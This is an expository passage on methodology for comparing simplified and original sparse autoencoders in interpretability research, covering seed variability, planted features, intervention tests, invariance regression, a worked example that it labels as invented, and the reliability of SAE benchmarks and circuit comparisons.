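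One remedy that keeps the sparsity rule unchanged is to remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back to the output. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. To compare two existing SAEs, it is enough to report the error outside PC1 separately.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test starts with a statement of what the tool is meant to measure and how researchers will use it. For example, "This latent measures how much of a page is in French, and we will use it to filter web pages" is specific enough to test and to determine which errors matter. If simplifying the tool changes the latent's scale, the researcher can move the filter's cut-off, but the filter won't work if the latent doesn't distinguish French from web code.

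The original and simplified versions should differ in only one part. The SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues and of Bricken and colleagues differ in both weight tying and the centring bias, so comparing them cannot show the effect of either one alone. To test two simplifications, such as removing both biases, a researcher should train all four combinations, because one change may matter only when the other is also made.

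A simplified sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the original should match in width, sparsity, training data and tuning. If the simplified SAE had seen less data, many of its latents would differ for that reason alone. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the latents had a close match in the reference SAE. After 50 million tokens, 28.9% did.

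Deshpande's study is a good example of how to tune. He chose the weight of his added loss term in short runs on separate data. His rule, set beforehand, was to take the smallest weight that reduced the probe mismatch by at least 10% and kept the error within 1% of the ordinary SAE's. He then kept that weight fixed and trained three new pairs of SAEs. The two SAEs in each pair started with the same parameters and saw the same tokens in the same order.

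### How much differs by chance

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can have mostly different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared such SAEs and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two SAEs shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M (32,768 latents each) and 30% on Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents each). Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise.

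If 58% of latents changed after a simplification on Pythia, that would be little evidence of an effect, because 58% change with the seed alone. It is more useful to compare the percentage of latents shared by two full SAEs, by two simplified SAEs, and by a full and a simplified SAE. If these are 42%, 42% and 40%, there is little sign that the simplification altered the latents, but if the last is 15%, it probably did.

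All three comparisons should use different seeds. Starting both SAEs from the same vectors, as Deshpande did, makes differences in scores easier to detect, but it can itself make their latents match. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and they suspect this helped another team match latents between layers.

A simplification can also change how much a tool's results vary by chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs. With ReLU and an L1 penalty at similar sparsity, 81% were stable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Higher stability therefore doesn't prove that a tool is better. It isn't always a loss when some latents are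 unstable, since deleting them had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, and those latents together covered much the same subspace in every run.

### Planted features

Synthetic activations with planted features can show which of two versions is wrong. The features should vary in strength, frequency and how they relate to each other. A test of tying, for example, needs both features with overlapping directions and a child feature that never occurs without its parent.

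How often each feature occurs needs particular attention because it can change the result of a test. When every feature in Korznikov and colleagues' data was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language models, all four kinds of SAE found mainly the most common features. A test with equal frequencies would have missed this failure in TopK.

A test with planted features should include some that share a small subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* planted 80 features with unrelated directions in 32 dimensions, plus 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They also found the plane, but the latents for the other 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If two versions of a tool disagree only about features like these, they may be representing the same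 structure with different axes.

### Effects in the network and controls

Two latents can fire on the same text while only one points in a direction the network uses. A researcher should therefore delete or strengthen matched latents in both versions and compare how the network's output changes. Delisle and Tan's results are a reason to do this in more than one way, such as setting the latents' readings to zero and replacing them with typical ones.

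Average results can hide differences on specific tasks. Deshpande inserted each SAE's reconstructions into GPT-2 and measured how far the model's next-word predictions moved from the originals. He had decided in advance to accept the new SAE if this distance was at most 1% larger than with the ordinary one. The distance was 1–3% smaller in all three pairs. But on sentences that require the model to choose between two names, like the one about Juana and Kristi, accuracy was 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAE in every pair.

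An untrained network is a useful control. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its training on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents remained stable across seeds. Automatically written descriptions of the latents still scored well, so their scores did not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts of the SAEs at, or close to, random values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on three standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. However, one version was only partly random, because its decoder columns had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. This still let training determine up to 36% of each column's squared length.

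### Comparing the readings

After running both versions through the same tests, the researcher can pair their latents on one set of activations and compare the pairs on another. For each pair, the researcher regresses the simplified latent's input on the full latent's input, separately for each kind of text, and uses the slopes to test metric invariance and the intercepts to test scalar invariance.

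Ordinary regression has a bias here. Noise in the full latent's reading flattens the line, so the slope comes out too low even if both latents respond equally to the feature. A labelled probe can again serve as the third measure:

slope = covariance(simplified, probe) / covariance(full, probe)

This removes the bias if the probe's errors are unrelated to either latent's errors. With planted features, the researcher can regress each version's readings on the true strengths, so no third measure is needed.

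The latents without counterparts show which kinds of feature the simplification may have lost. A researcher can sort them by frequency, strength and overlap with other latents, then compare them with the latents that lack counterparts between two seeds of the full SAE. Rare features will probably be over-represented in both groups. If the simplification itself loses features, more latents should lack counterparts than between the two seeds, and this excess should remain when the researcher also accepts combinations of latents as counterparts.

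### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher uses a ReLU SAE to estimate what share of each web page is in French, and wants to know whether a tied SAE would do as well. They train each version with five random seeds on the same activations. Before looking at any results, they decide to accept the tied SAE if it raises the average error by less than 2 percentage points, both overall and on each kind of page.

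They also include a latent for legal language so they can build a small multitrait-multimethod table of the correlations between the latents' average inputs on each page. The numbers in brackets are correlations between two seeds of the same version.

| | French, full | Legal, full | French, tied | Legal, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, full | (0.91) | | | |
| Legal, full | 0.09 | (0.91) | | |
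| French, tied | 0.82 | 0.08 | (0.93) | |
| Legal, tied | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | (0.94) |

The French latents from the two versions correlate at 0.82 and the legal latents at 0.72, far above any correlation between French and legal, so each latent has a counterpart in the other version. But if the versions differed only by chance, the French correlation should be about √(0.91 × 0.93) = 0.92, so tying has changed the French latent.

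French and legal readings correlate at 0.33 within the tied SAE but are nearly unrelated within the full SAE and across versions. The tied SAE seems to add something to both readings, as the activity wheel did when it made hunger and thirst scores agree. The researcher sorts the pages and finds that both tied latents also respond to leftover web code, which a tenth of the pages contain. Because this interference is the same in every run, the tied latents agree slightly better between seeds than the full ones do, and a researcher who tested only reliability would have preferred the tied SAE.

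Regressing the tied French latent on the full one gives a slope of 0.91. Adding a French probe as a third measure brings the slope to 1.00, so the two latents rise at the same rate and noise caused the lower estimate. Their zero points agree on plain pages, but on pages with web code the tied latent overstates the share of French by 20 percentage points. The pair therefore meets metric invariance (equal slopes) but not scalar invariance (equal slopes and zero points).

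The average error is 3.0 points for the full SAE and 4.7 for the tied one. In the five pairs of runs, the error increases by 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 points, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 1.55 to 1.85. The whole interval is below 2, so the tied SAE passes overall. This is stronger evidence than finding no significant difference, which could mean that there were too few seeds. On pages with web code, however, the error rises from 3 points to 20, so the tied SAE fails there. The researcher can use it on pages without web code, or strip out the code first.

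### How reliable the benchmarks are

Many researchers would skip most of these steps and compare the two versions on *SAEBench*. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested how well its scores support such a comparison. He ran each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, varying only the test's seed, and calculated how much two scores from single runs must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

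| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These limits cover only the noise of the test. Training seeds add more variation, so a comparison between versions needs larger differences. Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several common tests, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

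The last two tests in the table have a more serious problem, which is that a better SAE may score lower. Spurious correlation removal has the same design as Brzozowski and Chung's test, which deletes latents to separate profession from gender. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one class harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained longer. On synthetic data, with 10 latents deleted, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung's mixed results on their version are therefore weak evidence about aligned training.

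Probing scores tracked the true quality of synthetic SAEs fairly well, but they reached a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs. Two versions of an SAE could therefore score the same on probing and still differ considerably in how well their latents match the true features.

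Comparing circuits is no more reliable. A circuit is a set of network components that together produce some behaviour, and a researcher might check whether a simplified tool leads to the same circuit as the original. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) redrew the input data 100 times and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number of distinct connections in the two combined. Two circuits of ten connections that share five would score 5/15, or 0.33. The circuits changed substantially with the sample of inputs and the search settings. A component's effect varied widely from one input to the next, even when it was computed exactly.

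The method used to compare circuits can also affect the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied networks trained to choose steps in simple proofs. An ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero seemed to rely on many of the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions. But many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule had been choosing the same ones in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. So if a circuit changes after a tool is simplified, the change is meaningful only if it is larger than the change from redrawing the data and breaking ties differently.

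### Limits of the test

Planted features can only test for the kinds of structure the researcher thought to plant. Korznikov and colleagues' features are random, independent directions, and Chanin's data add hierarchies and correlations, but neither includes curves like those that represent days and years in Llama. Results can also depend on the details of the data. Across Chanin's variants of his synthetic data, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

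The number of matching latents depends on the cut-off. The usual cut-off, a cosine of 0.7, accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. In Ghosh and colleagues' SAE trained on 5 million tokens, 66.6% of the latents had the same best counterpart by encoder and by decoder, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. Reporting results for several cut-offs shows how much the count depends on this choice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a stricter cut-off reduced the share of stable latents for every kind of SAE but did not change how the kinds ranked. The matching procedure matters less. In both that paper and Delisle and Tan's study, allowing several latents to share a counterpart gave almost the same results as strict pairing.

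Two versions can also agree because both miss the same features. If both find only common features, as most of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs did, they will match well. Comparing them more carefully will not reveal the rare features they both miss. That requires evidence from outside both versions, such as a labelled probe or a planted feature.

### What researchers have done and what is still a proposal

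Published studies have carried out most of these steps separately. Paulo and Belrose compared seeds, Korznikov and colleagues planted features, as did Chanin, and Deshpande fixed a margin in advance and trained matched pairs. Delisle and Tan's experiment with the L1 term is closest to the whole design, because they changed one part, used five seeds at each L1 strength and tested the latents' effects on the network. No one appears to have done the full comparison for removing a bias, tying weights or constraining norms.

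Regressing one version's readings on the other's and building a multitrait-multimethod table for two SAEs are proposals based on an analogy with psychometrics. The website Mechanistic Validity makes similar proposals for circuits, including a multitrait-multimethod table and tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance between networks. Because a full invariance test would take a lot of work, the site suggests subtracting an untrained network's score instead. Subtraction corrects for different zero points but not for different slopes. If one tool scores 0.3 on the untrained network and 0.7 on the trained one, and another scores 0.1 and 0.3, the gains of 0.4 and 0.2 could still reflect the same feature on two scales.

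Researchers are not yet required to test a simplified tool against the original. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. They recommend checks such as random baselines, interventions and tests on new kinds of input, but not measurement invariance.
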